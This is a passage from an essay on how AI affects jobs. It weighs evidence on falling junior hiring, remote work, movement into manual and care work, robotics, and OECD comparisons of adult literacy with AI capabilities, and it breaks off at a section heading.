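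Timing also counts against this explanation, since the gap kept widening after rates had stabilised and begun to fall. The Federal Reserve then raised rates in September 2026, and investors and economists widely expect another rise on 9 December, according to Inquisitr's *U.S. employers shed 6,000 jobs even as unemployment rate falls to 4%* (2026). The September rise came too late to affect the June data, but it will make later figures harder to interpret.

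Over-hiring after the pandemic explains more of the decline. Office work could continue during lockdowns when much other work could not, and technology firms in particular went on to recruit heavily. By mid-2020, young people's employment in the most exposed occupations had risen about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall, complete by November 2022, only reversed the boom, and over-hiring does not explain the other 17. Leaving out technology firms and computing occupations makes little difference to the result.

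Some of the decline that followed ChatGPT's release probably wasn't due to AI either. In a February 2026 update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline became statistically significant only in 2024 when they used their fullest set of adjustments, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. AI is more likely to have had an effect by then, since few firms could have reorganised their work around ChatGPT within weeks of its release.

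Remote work is a more serious rival explanation. Lambert and Schindler argue that juniors are harder to supervise and learn more slowly when their colleagues are at home. In research they cite, software engineers who sat near their teammates received 18% more feedback on their code, and the youngest gained the most. The jobs that people can do from home are also largely the jobs that AI can help with. Rankings of occupations on these two measures have a correlation of 0.77, where 1 would mean the rankings were identical.

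When Lambert and Schindler considered AI exposure alone, it predicted a clear fall in the junior share of new hires. Remote work alone predicted a similar fall. When they considered both together, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often statistically indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised remote or hybrid jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

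The start of the decline also fits remote work better than it fits AI. The economist David Deming points out in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* that junior hiring began to fall behind early in 2022, months before ChatGPT. Fairlie and Wu found some sign of a link between graduate unemployment in 2026 and occupations that allow remote work.

Yet when Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method to the ADP payroll records, AI exposure still predicted a fall in junior hiring after they accounted for remote work. They think the results may differ because of the data. Lambert and Schindler used online profiles and classified people as junior by position, whereas the payroll study classified them by age.

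Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that young people did worse in occupations that are exposed to AI but can't be done from home. This evidence is weaker because those occupations include bank tellers, receptionists and filing clerks, and tellers had already been losing jobs to mobile banking for more than a decade.

The two explanations can both be true. Deming suggests that remote work prepared offices for AI, because a manager who already sends a junior written instructions and gets back a file can send the same instructions to a machine. On present evidence, remote work and the end of the pandemic boom probably account for much of the early decline, and AI for a growing but uncertain part of the decline since 2024. Neither interest rates nor remote work readily explains why young people's jobs declined most where people hand whole tasks over to AI.

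### The national picture in late 2026

The American economy as a whole shows no sign of mass technological unemployment. Carbonaro (2026), in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027*, reports that the unemployment rate was 4.0% in November 2026, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Employers shed 6,000 jobs that month, when economists had expected them to add more than 90,000, but one month's figure means little. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had put October's gain at 165,000 in *The Employment Situation* (2026), and later cut its estimates for September and October by 78,000 in total.

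Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, notes that the unemployment rate fell in November because people left the labour force, which has shrunk by a million in a year. This could fit the ladder-of-skill argument, which predicts that many people will eventually give up looking for work. But older workers are retiring and fewer immigrants are arriving, and both would shrink the labour force even without AI.

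Employers are hiring and dismissing few people. Whatever the reason, this makes it hard for people without jobs to find one, while those who have jobs are more likely to keep them. Slow hiring could produce some of the gap between exposed and less exposed young workers, because most people who enter jobs that require a degree do so at 22 or later. Brynjolfsson and colleagues doubt that this is the main cause, because they see a similar gap in occupations where few workers have degrees. Forecasters expect the slow hiring to continue. The Congressional Budget Office predicts about 31,000 new jobs a month in 2027 and an unemployment rate of 4.5%.

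Sam Altman warned in June 2025 that entry-level jobs were at serious risk. He had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by May 2026 than it had, and on 26 May he publicly changed his mind. "I'm delighted to be wrong about this," he told the head of an Australian bank, according to Fortune (2026).

Altman based his explanation partly on his own experience. TechRadar's *I'm delighted to be wrong about this* describes how he let an AI system answer his messages under the name "Sam's AI" and soon stopped, because he found he cared about dealing with people himself. This is weak evidence about entry-level work, because the head of a large company spends much of the day on relationships, while a trainee who cleans data or drafts contracts does not. Altman was right that nothing like a "jobs apocalypse" had happened, but the gap for young workers in jobs exposed to AI was still widening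 when he spoke.

### Age, experience and ability

A gap between 23-year-olds and 45-year-olds is a gap in experience rather than ability. Many of the young people employers are not hiring did well at good universities, and in a few years they could have outperformed some of the older workers who kept their jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces knowledge people can get from books and courses more easily than knowledge they pick up through practice. They found that young people's employment had grown more slowly in occupations that rely on formal knowledge.

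Hosseini and Lichtinger compare juniors from different universities, which gives a rough test of whether AI displaces the least able first. The largest declines were among graduates of moderately prestigious universities, with smaller declines among graduates of the most and least prestigious. University prestige is a poor measure of ability, and all graduates are far from the bottom of the skill ladder, but the pattern doesn't support the idea that AI displaces workers in order from least to most able.

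One payroll finding does come closer to the argument. In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have a degree, the gap between more and less exposed jobs extends to workers up to age 30. Experience seems to protect people less in those occupations, perhaps because there is less to learn.

A missing first job could still turn a gap in experience into a lasting gap in skill, because people learn much of what makes them valuable at work. Lambert and Schindler's model of hiring shows how a firm may stop training people who would have become good at the job. In steady state, a junior employee is worth

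V_J = (c − w + λV_S) / (r + λ + δ)

to the firm. Here *c* is what the junior adds in a year after subtracting the senior time spent on supervision, *w* is the junior's pay, λ is the yearly rate at which juniors become seniors, V_S is the value of a senior to the firm, *r* is the interest rate and δ is the rate at which juniors leave.

In a hypothetical firm, a junior adds $45,000 a year and is paid $60,000, so the firm loses $15,000 a year on each junior. But if a quarter of juniors become seniors each year, a senior is worth $100,000, *r* is 5% and δ is 20%, then V_J is $20,000, and hiring a junior is worthwhile if recruitment costs less than that.

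Suppose AI takes over some of the routine work, so that a junior adds only $30,000. V_J falls to −$10,000 and the firm stops hiring beginners, although they are as able as before. Remote work can have the same result without AI, by slowing how fast juniors learn. If they learn half as fast, V_J drops from $20,000 to about −$6,700. AI could also raise V_J by making experienced people more productive. If it raised the value of a senior to $130,000 but cut a junior's contribution to $30,000, V_J would be $5,000, and the firm might keep hiring beginners.

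Firms tend to train too few people even in normal times, because a trained employee can take the skill to a competitor. A trainee could in principle pay for the training by accepting a very low wage at first, but someone with rent to pay cannot go below the wage floor. Hiring requirements can therefore rise beyond what capable beginners can meet, simply because nobody will pay for the years they need to become useful.

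This changes the argument's premise about ability. In the invented workforce of 100, each person had a set level that training could raise slowly. But if people get to level 7 only by working for several years at level 5, machines that take over level 5 work can keep them from reaching level 7. A graduate with the talent to become an excellent lawyer would then be in much the same position as someone without that talent.

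Future payroll data can test whether this is happening. People who were 22 to 25 when ChatGPT appeared were 26 to 29 by June 2026. So far the gap is much smaller at ages 26 to 30 than at 22 to 25, which suggests that many of them eventually got jobs in these occupations. If the gap follows today's 23-year-olds as they get older, missing out on first jobs will have done them lasting harm. If it stays in the youngest age group, people are entering these occupations a few years late.

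Employers would also run short of experienced staff if they stopped training beginners for long. Experienced staff would then become more valuable until training beginners became profitable again. But a lawyer or an engineer takes perhaps ten years to become fully experienced, and on the faster forecasts AI would be able to do senior jobs well before the shortage became serious.

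## Can manual and in-person work absorb displaced office workers?

People who cannot get office jobs because of AI can look for work that AI doesn't yet do, most of which is manual or face to face. If employers prefer these newcomers, the least skilled people already doing that work could lose their jobs, even though no machine can do those jobs. But cheaper office work could also make the economy richer, and customers with more money would buy more construction, meals and care.

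A hypothetical town has 60 office workers and 40 manual workers, and AI eliminates 15 of the office jobs. If the town still needs only 40 manual workers and employers choose the former office staff, 15 of the original manual workers lose their jobs. If richer customers create 15 more manual jobs, everybody has work. If they create only ten, five people are out of work, probably the least skilled. Employers might hire those five as well at lower pay, but only if that pay stays above the wage floor.

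The newcomers also have to be better at the work, or look better to employers. A skilled accountant may be bad at calming a confused patient, and office work doesn't teach bricklaying. But an employer with too many applicants can ask for a diploma the job doesn't need, as some did when jobs were scarce after the 2008 financial crisis.

### Moving down the job ladder

After 2000, highly skilled workers in the United States seem to have moved into jobs that needed less skill and increasingly displaced less educated people from them. The pattern began before the 2008 financial crisis and became more obvious after it. *The Great Reversal in the Demand for Skill and Cognitive Tasks* (Beaudry, Green and Sand, 2016) attributes it to weaker demand for cognitive work after the technology boom collapsed. The paper argues that firms need many skilled people to install a new technology and fewer to keep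 it running.

Waiters and cleaners could therefore lose out even though computers had not improved at waiting tables or cleaning. But the damage was not permanent for most of them, since unemployment had fallen to 3.5% by 2019. Import competition and the financial crisis also hurt less educated workers in those years, so it is hard to tell how much of the harm came from competition with graduates.

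*The Individual-Level Patterns Underlying the Decline of Routine Jobs*, by Cortes, reviews two studies of Americans in routine, middle-paid office and factory jobs. One found that men who left these jobs had much faster long-run wage growth than men who stayed, even if they left for less skilled manual work. So moving down the ladder was not always a mistake, although someone who starts again at a lower wage can still earn less for years despite faster growth. The most able routine workers tended to move into professional jobs, and the least able into manual ones.

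The other study, by Cortes, Nir Jaimovich and Henry Siu, found that the people who had become less likely to hold routine jobs were mainly men with little education and women with an intermediate level of education. These groups also accounted for much of the growth in both low-paid manual work and the number of people without a job. Manual work absorbed some of the people who would once have held routine jobs, but far from all.

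AI may be starting a similar process inside offices. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) finds that in more exposed American occupations, the number of workers under 30 and the number without a degree both fell, while the number of graduates rose. The losses were concentrated among young people without degrees. In the most exposed quarter of occupations, 37% of workers have no bachelor's degree, and many of them do clerical work.

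The figures could mean that employers are giving graduates jobs that used to go to people without degrees, or that AI is replacing clerks faster than it replaces analysts. In either case, the people leaving these offices have fewer qualifications than those who remain, and they are the most likely to need manual or service work.

### Two models of pay

Bloom, Prettner and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and the skill premium*, describe an economy in which AI is good for less skilled workers. Robots compete with people who have no degree, and AI competes with graduates. Total output is

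Y = K^α × [β₃U^γ + (1 − β₃)S^γ]^((1 − α)/γ)

where K is ordinary capital such as buildings and assembly lines, U is the amount of low-skilled work done and S the amount of high-skilled work. Each kind of work combines people and machines:

U = (β₁L_u^θ + (1 − β₁)P^θ)^(1/θ)

S = (β₂L_s^φ + (1 − β₂)G^φ)^(1/φ)

L_u is the number of workers without degrees, P the stock of robots, L_s the number of graduates and G the stock of AI. The β terms are weights. The exponents θ, φ and γ set how easily one input can replace another, with higher values meaning easier replacement.

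In this economy, more AI lowers graduates' pay by replacing them. It also makes high-skilled work cheaper, so customers buy more of it and somewhat less low-skilled work, which puts some pressure on everyone else's pay. The pay gap between graduates and others narrows whenever φ is greater than γ, meaning that AI can replace graduates more easily than high-skilled work can replace low-skilled work. For example, a hospital can replace a radiologist with software more easily than it can replace its cleaners with more radiology.

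With illustrative values (γ of ⅓ and φ of ½), graduates earn 2.00 times as much as other workers when there is no AI. The ratio falls to 1.62 when the stock of AI is worth as much as the stock of industrial robots, and to 1.52 when it is worth twice as much. At the ratio of 1.62, the model's wage equations imply that graduates' pay is about an eighth lower than without AI and other workers' pay is about 8% higher.

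Bloom and colleagues keep the two groups of workers separate in their model, so no graduate takes a low-skilled job. Under their equations, if 10 million of the model's 58.4 million graduates moved into low-skilled work, the other workers' gain would shrink from about 8% to 5%. The gain would disappear if about 25 million moved, which is more than two in five.

On these numbers, low-skilled pay can withstand a large influx of workers, but they are weak evidence. Bloom and colleagues had no estimate of φ and chose its value for illustration. They warn that the pay gap hardly changes if φ and γ are close, and that more robots would offset part of AI's effect. In the model, there is also no wage floor and everyone has a job.

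*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) reaches a similar result using a different method. In its model, workers whom AI can fully replace earn no more than the price of AI, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. Workers who are needed both to build AI and to use it gain the most. Another group, whose work AI neither takes over nor draws people away from, receives a constant share of a growing national income. The income of a plumber in this group would grow at the same rate as national income.

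*Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage* (Althoff and Reichardt, 2025) predicts what would happen to individual workers. It uses a survey that has followed thousands of Americans since 1979 to estimate how five kinds of skill (manual, social, mathematical, technical and verbal) affect pay in different occupations. In its model, people choose an occupation each year, learn on the job, and can switch at a cost equivalent to about 29% of their wage.

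A worker whose skill falls short of what a task requires is less productive at it. If *d* is the shortfall in one skill on a scale from 1 to 7, productivity is multiplied by exp(−0.044*d*²). A shortfall of one level reduces productivity by about 4%, two levels by 16% and three levels by about a third. AI affects the economy by making people faster at some tasks, doing others by itself, and lowering the skill required for others, which Althoff and Reichardt call simplification. For someone three levels short, a tool that lowered the requirement by two levels would reduce the productivity loss from about a third to about 4%.

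The estimates, which use a language model's ratings of how AI would change each task, show average wages rising by 24% in the long run. Wages rise by more than 40% in the bottom half of the pay scale and hardly at all at the very top. The gains at the bottom come from simplification, which lets people with modest skills compete for jobs that used to exclude them. Wages fall for architects, engineers and executives because so many more people can do their work.

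The main movement is upward, contrary to the usual worry that displaced professionals will move down. In cleaning and building maintenance, for example, average pay rises more than in any other group of occupations while employment falls, presumably because some cleaners leave for better work and employers have to pay more to keep the rest.

The forecast depends on AI remaining a tool people use, rather than doing the simplified tasks alone. Althoff and Reichardt also assume that everyone works in some occupation, so their model cannot produce unemployment. By mid-2025, about 8% of the predicted shift in occupations' shares of total pay had appeared in American data. But wages showed no clear effect, and some of the change in employment began before ChatGPT's release, so other causes may have contributed.

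### Hands-on work in 2026

Unemployment among people without degrees is unusually low, whereas it should be rising if displaced graduates were pushing others out of manual and service jobs. A Wall Street Journal story from September 2026, carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima, reports an analysis by the Burning Glass Institute, a think tank that studies the labour market. Unemployment among people aged 22 to 34 without a college degree has rarely been lower in two decades. Graduates of the same age have had higher unemployment than now only during the pandemic and the slow recovery from the 2007–09 recession. More physical and in-person occupations tend to have lower unemployment relative to their own past levels.

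These comparisons are between each group and its own past. Graduates aged 25 to 54 still have a lower unemployment rate (2.7%) than people of the same age with only a high-school diploma (4.7%). For this reason, UnHerd (2026) objects to claims of a blue-collar boom. Unemployment rates also exclude people outside the labour force, who make up nearly a quarter of younger adults with only a high-school diploma and about one in seven younger graduates.

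InContext's *What's behind the decreasing college graduate unemployment advantage?*, a 2025 Indiana analysis, attributes the shrinking unemployment gap between graduates and non-graduates less to struggling graduates than to a long decline in labor force participation among young people without degrees. That decline would fit the ladder-of-skill argument, but it started well before language models, so they cannot be its original cause.

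The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* found less contrast between the groups, with similar increases in unemployment among young graduates and young non-graduates over two to three years. Its data end in March 2026 and cover people aged 22 to 27, while the Burning Glass analysis runs to July and includes people up to 34. The institute also published figures on where young people work and which kinds of job are growing.

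| Kind of work | Share of young graduates | Share of young non-graduates | Change in total jobs since 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Services | 12.5% | 26.8% | +6.2% |
| Farming, construction, repair and production | 4.3% | 21.5% | −1.5% |
| Transport and moving goods | 2.7% | 11.3% | +0.6% |

About a fifth of young graduates with jobs do manual or in-person work, compared with three-fifths of young non-graduates. Some graduates in service jobs need their degree for the work, but many don't. JBizNews' *College Grads Face Unemployment Above National Rate for Fifth Straight Year* reports a Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate that 41.5% of recent graduates were in jobs that don't usually require a degree in early 2026. According to the Economic Policy Institute, that share has risen only slightly in three years and was higher in 2017, so it doesn't show a recent mass move down the ladder.

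Service jobs have grown by 6.2% since 2023, as one would expect if richer customers were spending more on services. The supply of workers probably matters more. Gad Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, points out that older tradespeople are retiring, immigration has dropped and fewer and fewer Americans lack a degree. Unemployment in a shrinking group of workers would be low even if AI had added nothing to demand, because employers would be competing to hire them.

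AI has clearly raised demand for electricians, because data centres need a great deal of wiring. Electrical work makes up an estimated 45% to 70% of the cost of building one, according to the electricians' union. Fortune (2026) reports that the United States will need about 300,000 additional electricians over ten years, and 200,000 more to replace those who retire. Electricians' median pay was about $62,000 in 2024. Fortune also repeats a television presenter's story of three electricians under 30 who earn $240,000 to $280,000 a year at a data centre in Texas, but three people on one site are weak evidence of what the trade pays.

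Half a million openings for electricians over ten years is 50,000 a year. If just 1% of the roughly 36 million Americans in highly exposed occupations lost their jobs each year, that would be about 360,000 people, or seven for every opening. Other trades would take some, but total employment in construction, repair, production and farming has been shrinking. Demand for electricians may not last either, because a data centre only has to be wired once. Firms in the 1990s similarly needed more skilled people to install computers than to run them.

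Care work has room for far more workers. In 2025 the Bureau of Labor Statistics projected that jobs for home health and personal care aides would grow 17% over ten years, with roughly 766,000 openings a year, most of them to replace people who leave. The median aide earned about $34,900 in 2024, roughly a tenth less than the median bank teller. Public programmes pay for much of this care, so a shortage of aides does not raise their wages unless governments agree to spend more.

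### Are graduates changing course?

Some young workers and college graduates are moving into manual and in-person work. *She went to college to become a social worker* (Hsu, 2026) reports that apprenticeships in the skilled trades are attracting college graduates. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder, 2026) describes a marketing student who watched ChatGPT do the tasks from his summer internship and became a primary-school teacher through Teach for America instead. Enrolment in that programme rose 43% between 2022 and 2025. The number of people aged 24 and under in registered apprenticeships rose 20% between 2022 and 2024.

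These increases don't show how many people moved because of AI. Yoder notes that researchers have hardly any data on this, and a 20-year-old apprentice may never have considered an office job. People who move into teaching don't compete with the least skilled for jobs, because teaching generally requires a degree. A graduate who becomes an electrician may take an apprenticeship that a school leaver wanted, but a shortage of electricians leaves room for both.

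Tracking individual workers over time would settle much of this question. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) points out that studies of junior workers affected by AI do not yet track where they end up. It mentions a Brazilian study in which AI seemed to displace young people in administrative jobs but help those in production. That would be good for people already in factories, but it doesn't show that the displaced administrative workers moved into production jobs.

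So far, few displaced office workers have moved into manual and service work. The missing jobs for young people in American payroll records amount to less than 1% of employment, and the economy can absorb that many people fairly easily. If AI eliminated a tenth of office jobs within a few years, manual and service workers would face much more competition for jobs.

### Robotaxis, warehouse robots and humanoids

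Hands-on work can absorb people only while machines remain bad at it. Robots still lag well behind language models, but they do more paid work than they did when Frey and Osborne made their forecast in 2013. They have advanced most in driving. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gave about 50,000 paid driverless rides a week in May 2024, 250,000 in April 2025 and more than 400,000 early in 2026.

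Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million of these driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury. Waymo has an interest in the result, but records of its cars' crashes are public. The cars still have trouble with unusual events. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in the streets and the company suspended its service.

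Waymo's fleet had only about 2,500 cars in late 2025, whereas more than 3 million Americans drive trucks. Waymo also enters one city at a time, after long preparation. So drivers in most places probably have some years left in the job, but the obstacle to replacing them is increasingly how fast companies can expand rather than whether a machine can drive.

Automation can proceed without a machine that does everything, as it has in warehouses. Amazon installed its millionth robot in mid-2025, when it employed about 1.5 million people. Most of its robots move shelves, carts or parcels, and people still do much of the picking and packing. In 2025 Amazon also introduced Vulcan, a robot with a sense of touch. Vulcan can handle about three-quarters of the types of item in Amazon's warehouses at roughly the speed of a person, and it signals for human help with the rest.

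With a failure rate of one in four, Vulcan could not replace a worker at a single station. But a warehouse that sends all the difficult items to a few people might need only a quarter as many workers for that step. This makes Amazon's hope of replacing much of its warehouse workforce easier to believe.

Humanoid robots are much further behind. Figure, an American manufacturer, reported in November 2025 that its robots had loaded more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours during an 11-month trial at a BMW factory. Their forearms broke down more often than any other part. A full-time worker works that many hours in about eight months, and can do other jobs when the line stops. Home robots are even less capable. When 1X began taking orders for one in October 2025, it planned to have employees steer the robot remotely through chores it had not learned.

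The 1X robot cost $20,000, less than a year's pay for a home care aide. If a robot at that price could do an aide's job, low wages would give aides almost no protection from being replaced. They are protected because no such robot exists, and because manufacturers would need time to build enough if one did. The research firm Omdia estimated that companies shipped about 13,000 humanoid robots worldwide in 2025. Annual shipments would have to double almost ten times to reach 10 million.

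These figures date from 2025 and early 2026, and the companies were expanding fast, so they show which tasks are difficult for robots more reliably than how many robots are now in use. The superhuman AI researcher forecast for 2027 might quickly solve the problem of dexterity, as Amodei expects, but it would still need factories, motors and time to test robots around children and frail people. Even if the fastest forecasts are right, manual work will probably last longer than office work, perhaps by several years.

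Capable robots would also change who benefits. Althoff and Reichardt ran their model again with AI that can handle objects and drive. Average wages rose by 39%, more than with language models alone. But total pay in transport, production and office support fell by more than a quarter, and food service and farming went from large gains to large losses. Total pay in education and in community and social services more than doubled. The occupations that gained tended to employ people with more education, which was barely the case without robots. People with mainly manual skills would be near the bottom again, much as the ladder-of-skill argument supposes, although in the model they all still have jobs.

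### What customers pay for

Teaching and social work do well in that forecast partly because they depend on dealing with people. Many customers may also want a person even when a machine does the job as well. Surveys overstate this preference because respondents give up nothing by stating it. People's choices when the machine is cheaper or more convenient are better evidence.

Bank customers are a discouraging example. Most stopped relying on branches once they could bank on their phones, so apparently they had wanted the service and had only put up with talking to staff to get it.

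Taxi passengers have even paid extra to ride without a driver. In spring 2025, Obi, a company that compares fares, found that quoted fares in San Francisco averaged $20.43 for Waymo, $15.58 for Uber and $14.44 for Lyft. Some passengers were paying for novelty or a nicer car, and the rides may have differed in other ways. But Waymo could hardly have charged nearly a third more than Uber if most of its passengers had missed the driver.

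There is stronger evidence from medicine that people prefer to deal with a person. In an experiment published in 2019, Chiara Longoni, Andrea Bonezzi and Carey Morewedge offered students a free stress assessment. 40% signed up when a doctor would carry it out, compared with 26% when a computer would. A preference of that size would keep many doctors in work if patients did not have to pay much more to see one. But the experiment did not test whether students would pay more for a doctor, and it compared doctors with the computers of several years ago.

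Customers' preference for human workers is probably strongest where the relationship is a large part of what they are buying, as with a nursery teacher, a therapist or a carer who visits every day. It is weakest where they need the worker only to get something else, such as cash, a parcel or a ride to the airport. Many jobs open to people with few qualifications are of this second kind. Shop assistants, for example, offered human contact, but online shopping still eliminated many of their jobs.

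Caring for children and old people is the main exception, since it employs millions of people without degrees and most families would hesitate to leave it to a machine. It can therefore keep many less skilled people employed, but only if they are suited to it. The work depends more on patience and reliability than on test scores, so a displaced analyst has no obvious advantage over an experienced aide. Pay will depend more on whether families or governments can afford human carers than on whether families want them.

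## How many people can outperform AI, and can training raise their number?

People displaced from office jobs need care or manual work only if they can't find mental work that they do better than AI. Stuart Elliott, whose 2014 study compared machines with job requirements, later proposed comparing machines with people directly. In *Artificial Intelligence, Robots, and Work* (2018), he accepts that an economy can run on whatever work machines leave, as long as people can do it. Early factory work was simpler than the crafts it replaced, so workers could learn it quickly. If AI leaves only work harder than most people's present jobs, the workforce would have to become more skilled, which may not be feasible.

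Elliott's test of whether this time is different can be applied to any skill in three steps:

1. Find the level that machines have reached.
2. Count the people who are above that level.
3. Estimate how many more people education could raise above it.

AI would differ from earlier machines if few people were better than it at other important skills and education could not raise their number much.

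### Measuring adults' skills

Elliott began with literacy because three-quarters of American workers read something for their job every day, and because good data exist. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, runs the Survey of Adult Skills. Interviewers visit people aged 16 to 65, usually at home, and ask them practical reading and arithmetic questions. About 160,000 people in 31 countries and regions took part in the latest round, in 2022 and 2023.

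One question shows the results of a library search for books about genetically modified foods, with a short description of each book. The person has to pick the book that argues that both sides' arguments are flawed. This question is at Level 4 on a scale from below Level 1 to Level 5. A person's level is the one at which they answer about two-thirds of the questions correctly. Someone at Level 3 answers more than 90% of Level 2 questions correctly, but less than 30% of Level 4 questions.

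The table combines the OECD's descriptions of the levels with average results for its member countries, from *Literacy, numeracy and adaptive problem solving among adults in 2023*.

| Literacy level | What adults at this level can do | Adults at this level | Adults at or below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 | Understand single sentences and very short texts | 8.9% | 8.9% |
| 1 | Find clearly marked information on one page | 17.1% | 26.0% |
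| 2 | Find information in longer texts with some distractions | 31.4% | 57.4% |
| 3 | Compare and evaluate information across long or dense texts | 30.9% | 88.3% |
| 4 | Judge subtle claims in long texts on unfamiliar subjects | 10.6% | 98.9% |
| 5 | Probably weigh evidence across several difficult texts | 1.1% | 100% |

The last column can be read in the same way as the invented workforce of 100 people. A machine that reads at Level 1 is at least as good as about a quarter of adults, and one at Level 3 is at least as good as almost nine in ten. The results for arithmetic, which the OECD calls numeracy, are similar, with 86% of adults at or below Level 3.

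### How experts rated AI

In 2016 Elliott asked 11 computer scientists whether existing techniques could answer each question in the survey. They could assume that several people would spend up to a year and $1 million adapting the techniques. On average, they put computers at about Level 2 in literacy. Half of American adults had scored at that level or lower in 2012, and 12% had reached Level 4 or 5. Computers could answer questions by searching a text for keywords, but not when they had to understand it, as in the question about genetically modified foods, where no keyword leads to the right book.

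The OECD repeated the exercise in 2021 and published the results in *Is Education Losing the Race with Technology?* (2023). The experts now thought AI could answer about 80% of the literacy questions, 25 percentage points more than in 2016. That put AI close to Level 3, and 90% of adults in the countries surveyed were at or below that level.

The experts thought AI could solve about two-thirds of the numeracy questions, but they disagreed much more about these. Those who imagined one system that could reason about all the questions gave lower ratings than those who imagined a separate program for each type. AI's expected performance was close to that of adults at Level 2 on the easier questions and adults at Level 3 on the harder ones. If one uses Level 2, 57% of adults were no better than AI, and if one uses Level 3, 88% were.

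These were opinions about what AI could do, not test results, and at least some were too cautious. Three of the 2016 experts also forecast what computers would be able to do ten years later, and their answers suggested something close to Level 3. The second group of experts thought AI had reached that level after only five years, and expected it to solve both tests completely by 2026.

Researchers can now give the questions to a language model instead of asking experts. The published scores are mostly for PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds. In 2023 GPT-4 answered 85% of the reading questions correctly, according to the OECD's *Artificial intelligence and education and skills*, but it was still worse than students at mathematics. *PISA-Bench* (2025) found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, answered every available reading question correctly, although only a few questions were suitable for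 the comparison. Today's models solve research problems in mathematics, so they can almost certainly do the arithmetic in a survey of ordinary adults.

Hardly anyone can outperform AI on questions like these any more. A few of the best readers might do so on harder texts, but the survey has too few difficult questions to show what people at Level 5 can do.

### A test question is not a job

A machine can overtake most people on a reading test without putting them out of work within a few years. Most adults would now be unemployable if getting a job required a better reading score than a machine's, but American unemployment was low in 2019, three years after the experts had rated computers level with half the adult population. It was still low in November 2026, when AI could probably pass the whole test. Low unemployment today does not show that these jobs are safe, though, because Elliott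 expected employers to take decades to adopt such techniques.

The OECD calculated that 59% of workers read every day at work and were no better at it than the AI of 2021. AI might have done these workers' reading, but it could have replaced far fewer of them, because few people are paid only to read.

People taking a test are also given the right document and a clear question with a definite answer, whereas at work somebody has to notice that there is a question, find the relevant document and take the blame if the answer is wrong. AI's failures on whole tasks at Epoch AI, despite its high benchmark scores, suggest that this difference matters.

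Test scores also reveal less about a machine than about a person. Someone who understands a difficult contract can usually also explain it to a colleague and remember it next week, so employers can treat a reading score as a sign of those other abilities. A machine may be able to read the contract without having them. *From PISA to AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, points out that ChatGPT beats most students on such tests, and asks whether AI can control a rowdy classroom, place a tile on a roof or negotiate a contract.

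Adults with very low scores show that reading ability is only loosely tied to having a job. The OECD counts people as having low foundational skills if they score at Level 1 or below in literacy, numeracy or both. About seven in ten of these adults are working or looking for work, according to figures presented by Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education and skills. In some countries they are no more likely to be unemployed than people with medium skills, but they earn about $5 an hour less on average. Machines could already read as well as many of these adults before language models existed.

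The lower participation of people with low skills fits the ladder-of-skill argument, but it has several possible causes. They also have worse health, and some are migrants who read well in another language.

### Social and physical skills

Elliott thought people overestimate how good humans are at dealing with each other. Most people can recognise a face or answer a simple request, but by 2018 computers could too. Computers could not win the trust of an angry customer, but many people can't do that either. Elliott could not say whether AI's social skills were closer to the equivalent of Level 1 or Level 3 in literacy, because nobody had made the comparison.

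The OECD has since built scales for nine kinds of ability, in a project that Elliott leads. Level 1 on each scale covers problems that AI solved long ago, and Level 5 covers everything people can do. The OECD's *Overview of current AI capabilities* reports that in November 2024 experts rated the best systems at Level 3 in language, creativity, vision, and knowledge and learning. They rated them at Level 2 in problem solving, critical thinking, social interaction, handling objects and general robotics.

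At Level 2 in social interaction, a system can detect emotion from someone's tone and remember earlier conversations. The OECD's examples of what it would need for Level 4 include attracting a waiter's attention, noticing that a student has lost interest, and knowing when to interrupt a group. At Level 2 in handling objects, a robot can pick up things of various shapes in a fairly tidy, controlled space when speed doesn't matter. Most adults can do much more than this without training.

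Some of these ratings are out of date. Level 3 in problem solving includes mathematical and scientific problems stated in everyday language, which current models solve easily. The experts may also have underrated robots, since they named delivery robots and factory machines as the most advanced when Waymo's taxis were already carrying passengers through city traffic. The ratings for handling objects and reading a social situation are probably less outdated, because progress in those areas has been slower.

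The new levels describe stages in AI's development. Unlike with the levels in the adult survey, the OECD has not measured how many people are at each one. Some of the scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, as the OECD acknowledges in *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*. We can therefore use the scales to answer only the first question in Elliott's test, about the machine level. Nobody yet has a good answer to the second question for social skills.

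In May 2026 the OECD compared its scales with the requirements of about 900 occupations. *The OECD AI exposure measure* calculates the gap between what each job requires and what AI can do, and a gap of zero means AI meets the requirements. InvestmentNews' *OECD maps AI's biggest job risks* (2026) reports an average gap of 0.8 for office support, 2.0 for factory production, 2.5 for preparing and serving food, and 2.6 for sales. The average was 5.8 for law and education, and 6.4 for community and social services.

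This order fits the ladder-of-skill argument much better than the 2023 exposure scores do. The new measure is based on whether AI has all the abilities a job needs, rather than whether it could speed up parts of the work, so it is more relevant to whether AI could replace the worker. There are exceptions, such as firefighters, who are among the workers AI is furthest from matching.

But a small gap doesn't mean that a machine for the job exists, because the abilities may be spread across different systems, as in Elliott's 2014 comparison. The OECD also estimates that if AI's mental abilities rose by one level, jobs in computing, business and finance would become highly exposed too. AI has already risen by that much in at least problem solving.

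### Are adults becoming more skilled?

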